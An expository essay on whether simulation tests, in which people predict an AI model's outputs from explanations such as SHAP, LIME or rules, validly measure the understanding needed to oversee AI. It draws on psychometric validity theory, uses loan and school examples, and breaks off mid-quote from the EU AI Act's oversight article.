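# Construct Validity of Human-Subject Evaluations of AI Explanation Methods

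## How simulation tests of AI explanations work

An explanation method produces information meant to show a person why an AI model gave an output, such as a chart of the inputs that counted most, a written rule, or a comparison with earlier cases. Researchers develop these methods because most modern AI models work through calculations too large for anyone to follow, and the people who use or supervise a model often want to know what drives it. To find out whether a method works, researchers often run a simulation test, in which people study the explanations and then predict what the model will output. A person's simulation score is the share of outputs they predict correctly.

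Researchers commonly take a high score on a simulation test as a sign that the person understands the model. This matters because understanding helps people oversee AI systems, which means checking their outputs or actions and intervening when they are wrong. Psychologists and educational testers have long had to consider whether scores on their own tests reflect what the tests are meant to measure. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of some attribute, here a person's understanding of an AI model. Judging the construct validity of simulation tests requires knowing in some detail what people do in them.

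### Explaining one loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a very small model to decide on loans. The model takes three facts about an applicant: monthly income, monthly repayments on existing debts (both in thousands of dollars), and whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years (1 for yes, 0 for no). It computes

score = income − 2 × repayments − 3 × missed payment

and approves any application that scores 1 or more. An applicant who earns 3,000, repays 500 and has missed a payment gets 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, so the model rejects the application. What could the bank show someone who asks why?

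The explanation could be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Say the average applicant earns 4,000 and repays 1,000, and one in five has missed a payment. The average score is then 1.4. Compared with that average, this applicant loses 1 point for the lower income, gains 1 for the smaller repayments and loses 2.4 for the missed payment, which brings the score to −1. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, gives these numbers for a model this simple. LIME, another, runs the model on inputs close to the one being explained, fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and shows the weights.

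The bank could instead give a rule, such as "if the applicant has missed a payment and earns less than 4,000, the model rejects." This rule always holds for the bank's model, but it covers only some applicants and leaves out repayments. The bank could also show similar past applicants alongside the application, such as one who earned 3,200, repaid 600, had missed a payment and was rejected, and another who earned 3,000, repaid 400, had missed no payments and got the loan. A related method, the counterfactual explanation, gives a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, without the missed payment, this applicant would have scored 2.

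If a language model made the decision, the bank could ask it to explain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. In a chain of thought, the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before it answers, and in a post-hoc explanation, it justifies an answer it has already given. Either might mention the missed payment. But an attribution or a rule comes from a calculation on the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a language model's explanation is more text from the same model. Earlier studies that Hong and Roth review found that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

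People need explanations for models too complex to follow unaided. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested explanations of a loan model on 288 people. The model was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the outcome. It was built from 614 loan requests with eleven features each and was right about 83% of the time. Depending on their group, participants saw a bar chart of SHAP contributions, a rule with figures for how often it holds and how many cases it covers, the three most similar past requests, or three altered requests that would have changed the outcome. Each display leaves out most of what the 100 trees do. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, researchers have tested feature attributions, such as the SHAP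 chart, on people more often than other kinds of explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers usually sort tests of explanations into the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The levels differ in who takes part and what the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. A bank, for example, would give its loan officers the explanations and see whether they find more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the most direct evidence because it tests what the system was built to do, and they want such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline. These studies are slow and expensive because experts' time is scarce.

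Simulation tests are a form of human-grounded evaluation. Lay participants take the place of professionals such as loan officers and do a short, simplified task that preserves as much of the essence of the real work as possible.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and uses it as a proxy for quality, without involving human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human experiments have validated that type of explanation.

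The validity of the cheaper levels of evaluation depends on the more expensive ones. A short rule counts as a good explanation only if people do better with short rules, and a prediction task counts as a good test only if it retains what matters in the real job. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of what a simplified task must retain among the field's open problems.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

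In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given input. For example, a participant reads that a loan applicant earns 5,000, repays 1,500 and has missed no payments, then predicts whether the model will approve the loan. The model approves this one, with a score of 2. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong about who will repay.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the model's output for one input and predicts its output for an altered version. For example, the participant learns that the model rejected the applicant with the missed payment, then predicts what it would do if the same applicant earned 4,500. The model would still reject the applicant, because the score would rise only to 0.5. This test comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), and recent papers such as *Limitations of Automated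 Simulatability* (2026) still use its definitions of the two tests.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the name counterfactual simulation for a different task, in which the person finds a change that produces a desired output. Hase and Bansal dropped that task because predictions are easier to collect at scale than creative edits. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) still used it in *Rules or Weights?*, where 340 people moved a slider to change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom and so reverse a model's classification. On the wine data, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials if they had learned from feature weights and 26.8% if they had learned from rules. These figures are not directly comparable with the 50% that guessing earns on a yes-or-no prediction, because the tasks differ, and a score on one is weak evidence of how the same person would do on the other.

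A participant's score also includes correct predictions they would have made without the explanation. Most studies therefore measure the explanation's effect as accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them.

### The experiment of Hase and Bansal

Simulation tests existed before 2020, but Hase and Bansal judged that none had isolated what the explanations contributed. Their own experiment used two small neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. The other used tabular data (rows of named attributes) from census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right about 83% of the time.

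Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two who had not understood the procedure and one who had finished far too quickly. Ten participants returned for a second test with different data and a different explanation method, bringing the total to 39 tests.

The forward test had four phases:

1. The participant studied 16 examples, each with the true label and the model's prediction, but without explanations.
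2. The participant put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. This gave the "Pre" score.
3. The participant returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations attached.
4. The participant again predicted the outputs for the inputs of phase 2, which gave the "Post" score.

The counterfactual test needed only two rounds. In the first (Pre), participants saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels, the model's predictions and an altered version of each input, and predicted what the model would do with the altered version. In the second (Post), they repeated the task with explanations of the original predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement from Pre to Post to the explanations alone. That is a little too strong, since no group repeated the task without explanations, and people may improve on items simply because they have seen them before.

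Besides the comparison with unexplained examples, three features set the design apart from earlier tests. First, Hase and Bansal explained one set of items and tested people on another, whereas three earlier studies had used the same items for both. In the task as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants get an explanation of the same input whose output they must predict, and many explanations reveal that output. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability. In the bank's case, anyone who adds the attributions to the average gets −1 and knows the application failed, without having learned anything that would help with the next applicant.

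A visible explanation can help participants predict a model's outputs. In Rawshan and colleagues' mushroom data, participants who had learned from a decision tree predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly with the tree on screen and 63.9% with it hidden. The researchers had chosen items on which the tree agreed with the model 90% of the time, so someone could have scored about 90% just by following the tree correctly.

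Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions in each class, so that participants could not do well merely by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the model's output. Participants had to answer every item, whereas an earlier test of rules had let people abstain, which favours rules that are very accurate but cover very few cases.

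The study compared five explanation methods. Two of them, LIME and Anchor, already existed; Anchor searches for if-then rules. The Decision Boundary method displayed a series of small edits that moved an input into the other class. Unlike these three, the Prototype method was itself a classifier. It labelled each input by its nearest stored case and displayed that case. The Composite method combined the information from all four. Participants gave 2,166 responses, which are grouped in the table by type of data and by type of test. The figures are changes in accuracy from Pre to Post, in percentage points, with the margins of their 95% confidence intervals.

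| Method | Text data | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

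Only the two effects in bold are distinguishable from zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points from a starting average of about 71%, and prototypes raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.53 points from a starting average of about 63%. Even these results call for some caution, because twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one significant result on average even if no explanation had any effect. Neither result (p = .014 and p = .032) would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

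The other eighteen results are also weak evidence that the methods don't help. With margins of error of 8 to 13 points, the tests would usually have missed a true improvement of 5 points. Hase and Bansal note this limitation and attribute the wide intervals partly to their decision to show everyone the same items, which kept the comparison fair but meant that each additional test added less information.

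In one simulation test, the explanations did little to help participants predict how a model would rate an altered film review. The model had rated the original review positive, which called the film bittersweet and rich with human events. The altered version called it "teary" and "devoid" of human events, and the model's rating changed to negative. Anchor had explained the original rating with the single word "bittersweet", so its rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction. LIME had given small weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the rating would stay the same. Across methods, 7 of 13 answers were correct, about what guessing would give.

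Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the Composite got the highest ratings, but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The Composite included everything the other methods showed, yet it produced no clear gain in accuracy. Simulation tests therefore measure something different from people's own sense of having understood.

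### How often researchers test explanations on people

Tests with human participants are still uncommon. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study of any kind, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. The survey excluded human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

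Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower share in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, with human tests in 128 of 18,254 papers. They looked only at papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they will have missed many. An older survey of 300 papers, which they cite, put the share at one in five. A tenth to a fifth seems a fair estimate for the main machine-learning conferences. In many of the human tests that Suh and colleagues found, researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable to them. A simulation test is fairly demanding by comparison, and Rong and colleagues count forward simulation among the most prominent ways of testing what people actually understand.

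Lately the person has begun to drop out of the simulation test as well. *ConSim* (2025) describes the predictor in such tests as usually a human and then uses a language model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did the same on a larger scale: five language models predicted the answers of 18 others on 7,000 altered questions, with and without the answering model's own explanation. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible,

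(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

and report that explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. For comparison, Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on tabular data comes to about 38%, if one takes the average starting accuracy as the baseline.

Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this kind of test is functionally grounded and needs support from human evidence. The evidence so far is not encouraging. When Hong and Roth gave the same yes-or-no items to 28 people and a language model, the people and the model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. The people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% once they could read the explanations, but their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

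In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of curves. Highlights marked the parts of each curve that the AI had used. The task was made artificial so that ordinary knowledge would not help. Even in the group whose highlights were fully correct, only some people predicted well above chance. When asked what pattern the AI had relied on, some participants who had accurately predicted its decisions described the wrong one.

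A person can also predict a model's output correctly because the model happens to match an idea the person already has. Popowski (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argues from an experiment with 1,250 people that accurate prediction requires such a match. In the bank example, two participants who both score 80% may know very different things about the model. One may have worked out all three terms of the formula but made arithmetic mistakes on two of the ten applications. The other may have noticed only that missed payments lead to rejection, without realizing that debts count double, and still got eight right.

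## Construct validity and the argument from test score to oversight

Pupils can get the same test score for different reasons, like the two loan-test participants who both scored 80%. Suppose a school gives its 14-year-olds a written test of 40 mathematics word problems and admits those who solve at least 30 to an advanced course. Two pupils solve 28. One understands the mathematics but reads slowly and runs out of time, while the other reads fast and has memorized procedures without knowing when to use them. The school can't observe mathematical ability directly, so it needs indirect evidence that the marks reflect it. Psychologists began to work out what such evidence should look like in the 1950s.

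### Testing a construct through its predicted relations

The term construct validity came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which met from 1950 to 1954 to decide what test developers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* and distinguished it from simpler kinds of validation. A school that only wants to forecast marks in an advanced mathematics course can wait a year and correlate its test scores with those marks. If it wants to know whether pupils have learned this year's syllabus, it can check that the test problems are a fair sample of the syllabus. Construct validation is for qualities that no outcome or body of content fully defines, such as mathematical ability or a person's understanding of an AI model.

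Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume affects their test performance. It gets its meaning from its expected relations with other things, which they call a nomological network. The network for mathematical ability might include the expectations that it grows with teaching, that pupils who have it can solve problems aloud as well as on paper, and that it is unrelated to handwriting. Each expectation yields a prediction about the test. If marks don't change after a term of good teaching, or if neat writers get the best marks, something is wrong.

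When a prediction based on a test fails, it may be hard to tell why. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Suppose pupils who score high on a mathematics test do no better than others in physics. The test may be bad, the physics course may need little mathematics, or the physics teacher may grade carelessly. Test developers naturally prefer to blame the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that a developer who does so without finding a better theory is on the way to delusion. When a test is used in practice, they put the burden of proof on the test.

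Cronbach and Meehl also offer a way to set rough limits on validity. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variation they have in common. Suppose the school defines mathematical ability as independent of reading, and the marks correlate .40 with a reading test. Then at least 16% (.40²) of the reliable variation in marks has nothing to do with mathematical ability. If the marks also correlate .60 with how well pupils solve problems aloud, a decent but imperfect sign of ability, then a tentative lower limit for the share that ability explains is 36% (.60²). The true figure would lie between 36% and 84%. They use these numbers for an imaginary test of creativity, and they expect further studies to narrow the range.

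Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Researchers who test AI explanations can borrow good methods from psychology, but they shouldn't assume that a psychological questionnaire is valid just because it is well known.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

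Any test score depends partly on the attribute being tested and partly on the testing method. The school's marks reflect skill at timed written tests as well as mathematics. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating the two influences by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods each. The school could assess mathematics and reading, each with a written test and an interview. Measures of the same attribute should agree even when the methods differ, which is convergent evidence. They should also agree more than measures of different attributes do, which is discriminant evidence.

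In a hypothetical example, a good result would be a correlation of .60 between the written mathematics test and the mathematics interview, .45 between the written mathematics and reading tests, and .25 between the written mathematics test and the reading interview. If the two written tests correlated at .80 and the two mathematics measures at only .35, the school would mostly be measuring how good its pupils are at written tests.

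Lee and Harris (2026), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the extent to which observed scores are consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. Numerically, it is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale of agreement between measurements, with reliability at the end where the methods are most similar and validity at the end where they are most different. The school would check reliability by setting 40 similar problems a week later, and validity through the interviews. A reliable test can still be invalid, since the slow readers will do badly both times.

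A test can also lack validity because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognizing people's states of mind, correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but .29 to .48 with parts of the mental-alertness test. The sense-of-humour part correlated more highly with a test of prose comprehension than with either of the other two social parts. These correlations gave no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

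### Ratings of explanations that could not be told apart

Few researchers who study AI explanations check for this problem. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) did, in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, and found an extreme case. They asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why an AI had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. One was a short text from ChatGPT, which had also classified the review. The other highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier's decision. For each of six reviews, participants marked on a five-point scale which explanation was better, answering two or three questions about each of six qualities: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (how much mental effort an explanation takes).

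The questions within each scale agreed well with one another, with values of .71 to .88 on a standard index of consistency. But five of the six scales were almost interchangeable. After allowing for random error, Naveed and colleagues estimated a correlation of about .99 between satisfaction and understandability and .96 between trust and decision support, and every pair among the five correlated at .87 or higher. A common rule limits how strongly a scale should correlate with other scales, based on how closely its own questions agree. The limit was .87 for satisfaction and .84 for understandability, both below the .99 correlation between them. The sixth scale, cognitive load, had correlations of only .21 to .35 with the others. This difference may be partly due to wording, because the cognitive-load questions were the only ones on which picking an explanation counted against it.

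Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating. Campbell and Fiske mention an early example, a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. In the fake-review study, participants who liked one explanation better probably favoured it on nearly every question. All the scales used the same format, so the study had no second method to separate the qualities being rated from the effect of how the questions were asked.

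The team nevertheless kept the six scales because, they argued, each was consistent and earlier work treats the qualities as distinct. They reported that participants preferred the ChatGPT text on all six, and called the order of the six results provisional. The preference is clear, with average ratings between 0.83 and 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, but five of the results are close to being a single result. The understandability ratings also cannot support a claim that people understood the AI. The researchers built the texts around the signs that shoppers use to spot fake reviews and did not try to reproduce the classifier's logic, so a participant could find a text clear and learn nothing about the classifier.

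Simulation scores do better on discriminant evidence. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed six questions about how predictable a system feels, then had 200 people answer them and predict the outputs of a model that classifies the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the model felt but not how accurately people predicted it. Making the model more random reduced accuracy without changing how predictable the model felt. People who felt able to predict the model tended to predict it better, but those who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. A simulation score is therefore not just another measure of general approval, though several other rival interpretations remain.

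### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, groups the rival interpretations under two threats. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. If the school's test has no geometry, a pupil who is very weak at geometry can appear to be good at mathematics. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can make a test too hard for some pupils, such as slow readers, or too easy for others, such as one whose tutor happened to set the same problems.

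Both threats apply to simulation tests. A test in which people only predict a model's output doesn't measure whether they know when that output is likely to be wrong. A former loan officer may also predict a loan model's outputs well from general knowledge about lending.

Whether such knowledge is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick points out that reading skill is a legitimate part of a score used only to forecast success at something that requires reading. If the advanced course involves a lot of reading, the school could use its slow readers' low marks to predict how they will do in it, but not to judge their mathematics. Similarly, lending experience contaminates a score meant to measure how well someone understands this particular model, but it may be entirely relevant if the bank wants to know who will oversee the model well.

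Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. If the school's test keeps capable slow readers out of the advanced course, he would treat that as evidence about what the marks mean, because the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement.

### Borsboom's objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this tradition concentrates on evidence and correlation. They instead define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Among primary-school children, for example, shoe size correlates with arithmetic marks because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure arithmetic ability. Comparing children of the same age could expose this case, but a test might fit every known correlation and still measure something else.

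Their definition is simple and hard to fault as an account of measurement, but it has two gaps as a guide to practice. First, it doesn't include a way to establish the causal claim. The obvious way is to gather the kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl, and Campbell and Fiske, described. Second, it doesn't cover whether a test suits its purpose. If a test is so easy that every able pupil gets 39 or 40, the school can't use the marks to choose among those pupils, even if mathematical ability causes all the differences in marks. Shepard (2016) argues that since people always design tests for some purpose, they should also organize validation around particular uses. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint handbook of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, likewise treats validity as a property of interpretations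 and uses, not of tests.

Users of simulation tests still have to face Borsboom and colleagues' question of whether understanding causes the scores. Understanding of a model is not obviously a single attribute that people have more or less of, and it could be a loose collection of separate facts. Even if the attribute exists, correct predictions may come from something else, such as the prior ideas that Popowski describes. An argument for a particular use of a test can include this causal question as one of several parts.

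### The five premises

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned the idea of such an argument into a method in papers from 1992 onwards. The tester writes down every step between people's answers and the decision based on them, then looks for evidence on each step, especially the most doubtful ones. A contributor to the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* considers this the part of modern validity theory most useful to people who have to validate tests.

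The *Standards* list the claims behind a mathematics test for admission to an advanced course, and the same pattern fits simulation scores. The table shows the two versions side by side.

| | School mathematics test | Simulation test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The advanced course requires the skills in the test. | Predicting the model is part of the understanding that oversight needs. |
| 2 | Marks reflect those skills and not, say, reading speed. | Scores reflect the ability to predict the model and not a shortcut. |
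| 3 | Marks are stable, and practice at the test does not pass for the effect of teaching. | Scores are stable, and researchers can separate learning effects from effects of the explanation. |
| 4 | Pupils can use the skills on problems unlike those in the test. | The ability carries over to cases unlike those in the test. |
| 5 | Pupils with higher marks do better in the course. | People with higher scores are better at oversight. |

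Predicting a model helps an overseer mainly if it makes the model's errors easier to find. A loan officer who knows that the bank's model rejects everyone who has missed a payment and earns less than 4,000 can look for good applicants in that group. Experiments in which people learn to predict a model and then catch more of its errors would support premise 1. The premise would be doubtful if good overseers did not need to predict the model. An officer could, for example, assess each application independently and compare the result with the model's. It is also possible that an officer could predict every rejection without knowing which ones are mistakes.

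Premise 2 has a precedent in psychology. Researchers once measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire, which is close to a simulation test with a human in place of the model. Cronbach and Meehl report a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on how a judge perceived people in general, so a high score did not prove that the judge had understood that particular person. Participants in simulation tests may similarly rely on what they know about loans, film reviews or AI in general. This would be less of a worry if they kept scoring well on items where the model departs from common sense and could also describe what the model responds to. The premise fails if people who have never seen the model do almost as well. In Baer and colleagues' study, some participants predicted the model accurately but named the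 wrong pattern, which is already evidence against the premise.

Suppose people's simulation scores correlate .50 with their accuracy at guessing who will actually repay a loan, measured before they have seen the model. If understanding the model is by definition separate from that skill, then at least 25% of the reliable variation in scores (the squared correlation) is irrelevant to understanding the model.

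The first half of premise 3, stability, requires scores to be reliable, so people who do well on one set of items should do well on an equivalent set a week later. If they don't, the scores are mostly noise and can't predict anything else about a person. The second half concerns practice effects, which are changes in a score that come from having taken the test before. Researchers can check for these by comparing people who repeat a test with explanations to people who repeat it without them. If both groups improve equally, the explanations did not contribute to the improvement.

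Overseers often matter most in unusual cases, but test items are usually ordinary. A participant learns little from sixteen typical loan applicants about one with a very high income and enormous debts. Researchers can test premise 4 by adding items that resemble the studied examples (near transfer) and items that differ greatly from them (far transfer). If the participants who do better on the near-transfer items also do better on the far-transfer items, the results support the premise. If not, the score measures only a narrow skill, and the test underrepresents the construct, in Messick's terms.

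Finally, the criterion, the outcome that simulation scores are supposed to predict, is success at oversight. A simple measure of it is the error-catching rate, the share of the AI's errors that a person detects. A clear positive correlation between this rate and simulation scores would support premise 5. A correlation near zero would count against it, though Cronbach and Meehl's three readings would apply: the simulation test may be poor, understanding may matter less for oversight than people suppose, or the experiment may have included too few errors to catch. Cronbach and Meehl also caution that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. For example, an officer who flags half of all applications will catch many errors without understanding the AI.

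Strong evidence for premise 5 can make evidence for the other premises unnecessary only where conditions stay the same. Cronbach and Meehl concede something similar for narrow purposes, since an employer who uses a test with wooden blocks doesn't care about blocks as long as the score predicts something useful. But once the bank replaces its model or starts lending to small businesses, a correlation from the old setting is a weak guide to the new one unless someone knows why it held. AI models change so often that overseers will regularly be in this position. The *Standards* likewise hold that a strong correlation between an employment test and job performance is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test, and that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not reduce the need for evidence on the others.

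### Ranking people and ranking explanation methods

A bank might use simulation scores to decide which of its officers should oversee a model, but most researchers, including Hase and Bansal, use them to compare explanation methods. Messick allows for both uses, since he holds that scores can describe groups, objects and institutions as well as persons. Each use needs its own evidence. Similarly, a school that uses marks to assess students would need separate evidence to compare two textbooks by the average marks of the classes that used them.

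A test that is useless for ranking people can still be good enough for comparing explanation methods. If a school assigns textbooks to pupils at random, slow readers will be about equally common in each group. Their trouble with reading distorts the ranking of pupils but largely cancels out when the groups' averages are compared. Random error averages out in the same way. Suppose people's true simulation accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and random error has a standard deviation of 9. The test's reliability is then 9/(9 + 81), or .10, which is too low for choosing overseers. Yet with 200 people per explanation method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of just under 1 point, so a true difference of 5 points would be easy to detect.

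If one textbook contains problems almost identical to those in the test, its pupils will get higher marks without having learned more mathematics, even if the marks still correctly rank the pupils using each textbook. According to a distinction Cronbach and Meehl cite, a test is sound if coaching improves both the marks and the pupils' schoolwork, but a poor measure of what the school cares about if coaching improves only the marks. An explanation method may likewise coach people for a simulation test, improving only their scores.

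The next table shows, with invented figures, how this could look at the bank. Half the officers see attribution charts and the other half see similar past cases.

| Officers | Simulation score | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Charts, lower-scoring half | 65% | 30% |
| Charts, higher-scoring half | 85% | 50% |
| Past cases, lower-scoring half | 60% | 45% |
| Past cases, higher-scoring half | 80% | 65% |

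Within each group, the officers who predict the model better also catch more errors, so the bank could reasonably use the score to choose among officers who saw the same kind of explanation. But if it used the score to choose between the explanations, it would pick the charts, which have the higher average score (75% against 70%), and its officers would catch 40% of the errors instead of 55%. This could happen if the charts made the model's rule easy to learn but also made it look so reasonable that officers stopped questioning it.

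To justify ranking explanation methods by simulation score, researchers need to show that the scores correlate with oversight performance across methods. A correlation across people would only support ranking people. Each method supplies one data point to the across-method correlation, however many people take part. With five methods, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, even a correlation of .85 would not differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

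## The understanding that oversight needs

The argument that simulation scores are evidence about oversight first assumes that the understanding an overseer needs includes the ability to predict the model. Judging this assumption requires knowing what overseers do and which kinds of understanding help them do it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors a system, assesses the risks, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves the system alone. In its main example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has made a mistake, judges that this endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and corrects the report. Other people oversee the tool less directly. A clinical safety officer follows trends in its errors, and a committee can restrict it to certain groups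 of patients.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Their examples include outputs that depart from the expected pattern, outputs that break a rule of the field, disagreement with a reliable outside benchmark, and signs that the cases differ from those in the training data. Only the first clearly requires the overseer to know what the model normally does. A radiologist, for example, can recognize a medically impossible diagnosis without knowing anything about the tool.

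Overseers need more than understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account with four requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize and reduce risks, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. A loan officer who understands a model perfectly will correct few of its errors if her manager doesn't let her overrule it.

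### Six abilities

"Understanding" is a vague word for what the overseer needs to know. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose breaking it into abilities that researchers can test. They collected candidate abilities from philosophy, psychology, education and AI research and grouped them into six: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They illustrate these with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

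Recognizing means knowing what a piece of information stands for. A hiring manager who sees that the system ranked April tenth can follow its recommendation without knowing anything else about the system. Assessing means judging accurately when an output, or another aspect of the system, is inadequate or too risky. Background knowledge is sometimes enough for this, but to judge whether April's ranking was fair, the manager may need to know how the system produced it. Predicting means anticipating roughly what the system will do with a given input. A recruitment consultant may have seen enough applications to know that April will rank well at a particular company.

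Intervening means acting on the system to reach a goal. April could rewrite her application to get a better ranking, or a developer could change the system to make it fairer. Explaining means giving the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts work together. Designing, the most demanding of the six, means specifying the parts and their organization so that the system meets its requirements. Speith and colleagues don't count training a neural network as designing, because the person who trains it doesn't specify how it works.

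They arrange the abilities in a pyramid but allow for exceptions. Someone may be able to explain an output but not know enough about hiring to assess whether it was appropriate. A person can also assess an output as inadequate without having been able to predict it.

Forward simulation tests predicting, and so does counterfactual simulation as Hase and Bansal defined it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's older task, in which a person looks for a change that would produce a desired output, tests intervening. Hase and Bansal dropped that task, so their test no longer covers the ability to intervene. Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, whereas intervening usually requires them to know which inputs matter.

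Assessing is probably the ability overseers need most, and researchers have found ways to test it. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment in which LIME's developers asked participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies. A participant who can predict both classifiers equally well might still not know which to trust.

The abilities a person needs for oversight depend on their role. If April suspects discrimination, she needs to assess what led to her rejection. An outside auditor, whom Speith and colleagues call Sam, has to assess the system's statistics and predict whether its outputs will stay fair.

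The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose objection Speith and colleagues discuss, thinks researchers should work directly on the goals that understanding is supposed to serve, such as fairness. Applied to simulation tests, her advice would be to measure how well people oversee a model instead of how well they understand it. Speith and colleagues reply that many goals require the same few abilities, and that researchers have to identify these abilities to know what an explanation contributes. Krishnan's advice is good for a bank that has the resources to test its officers on the actual job, but the bank would have to repeat the test with every new model, and it would learn little from a failure about what to teach the officers.

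### The legal standard

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, has its own standard of understanding for people who oversee "high-risk" systems. These include systems that banks use to judge whether a person is creditworthy. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

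- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
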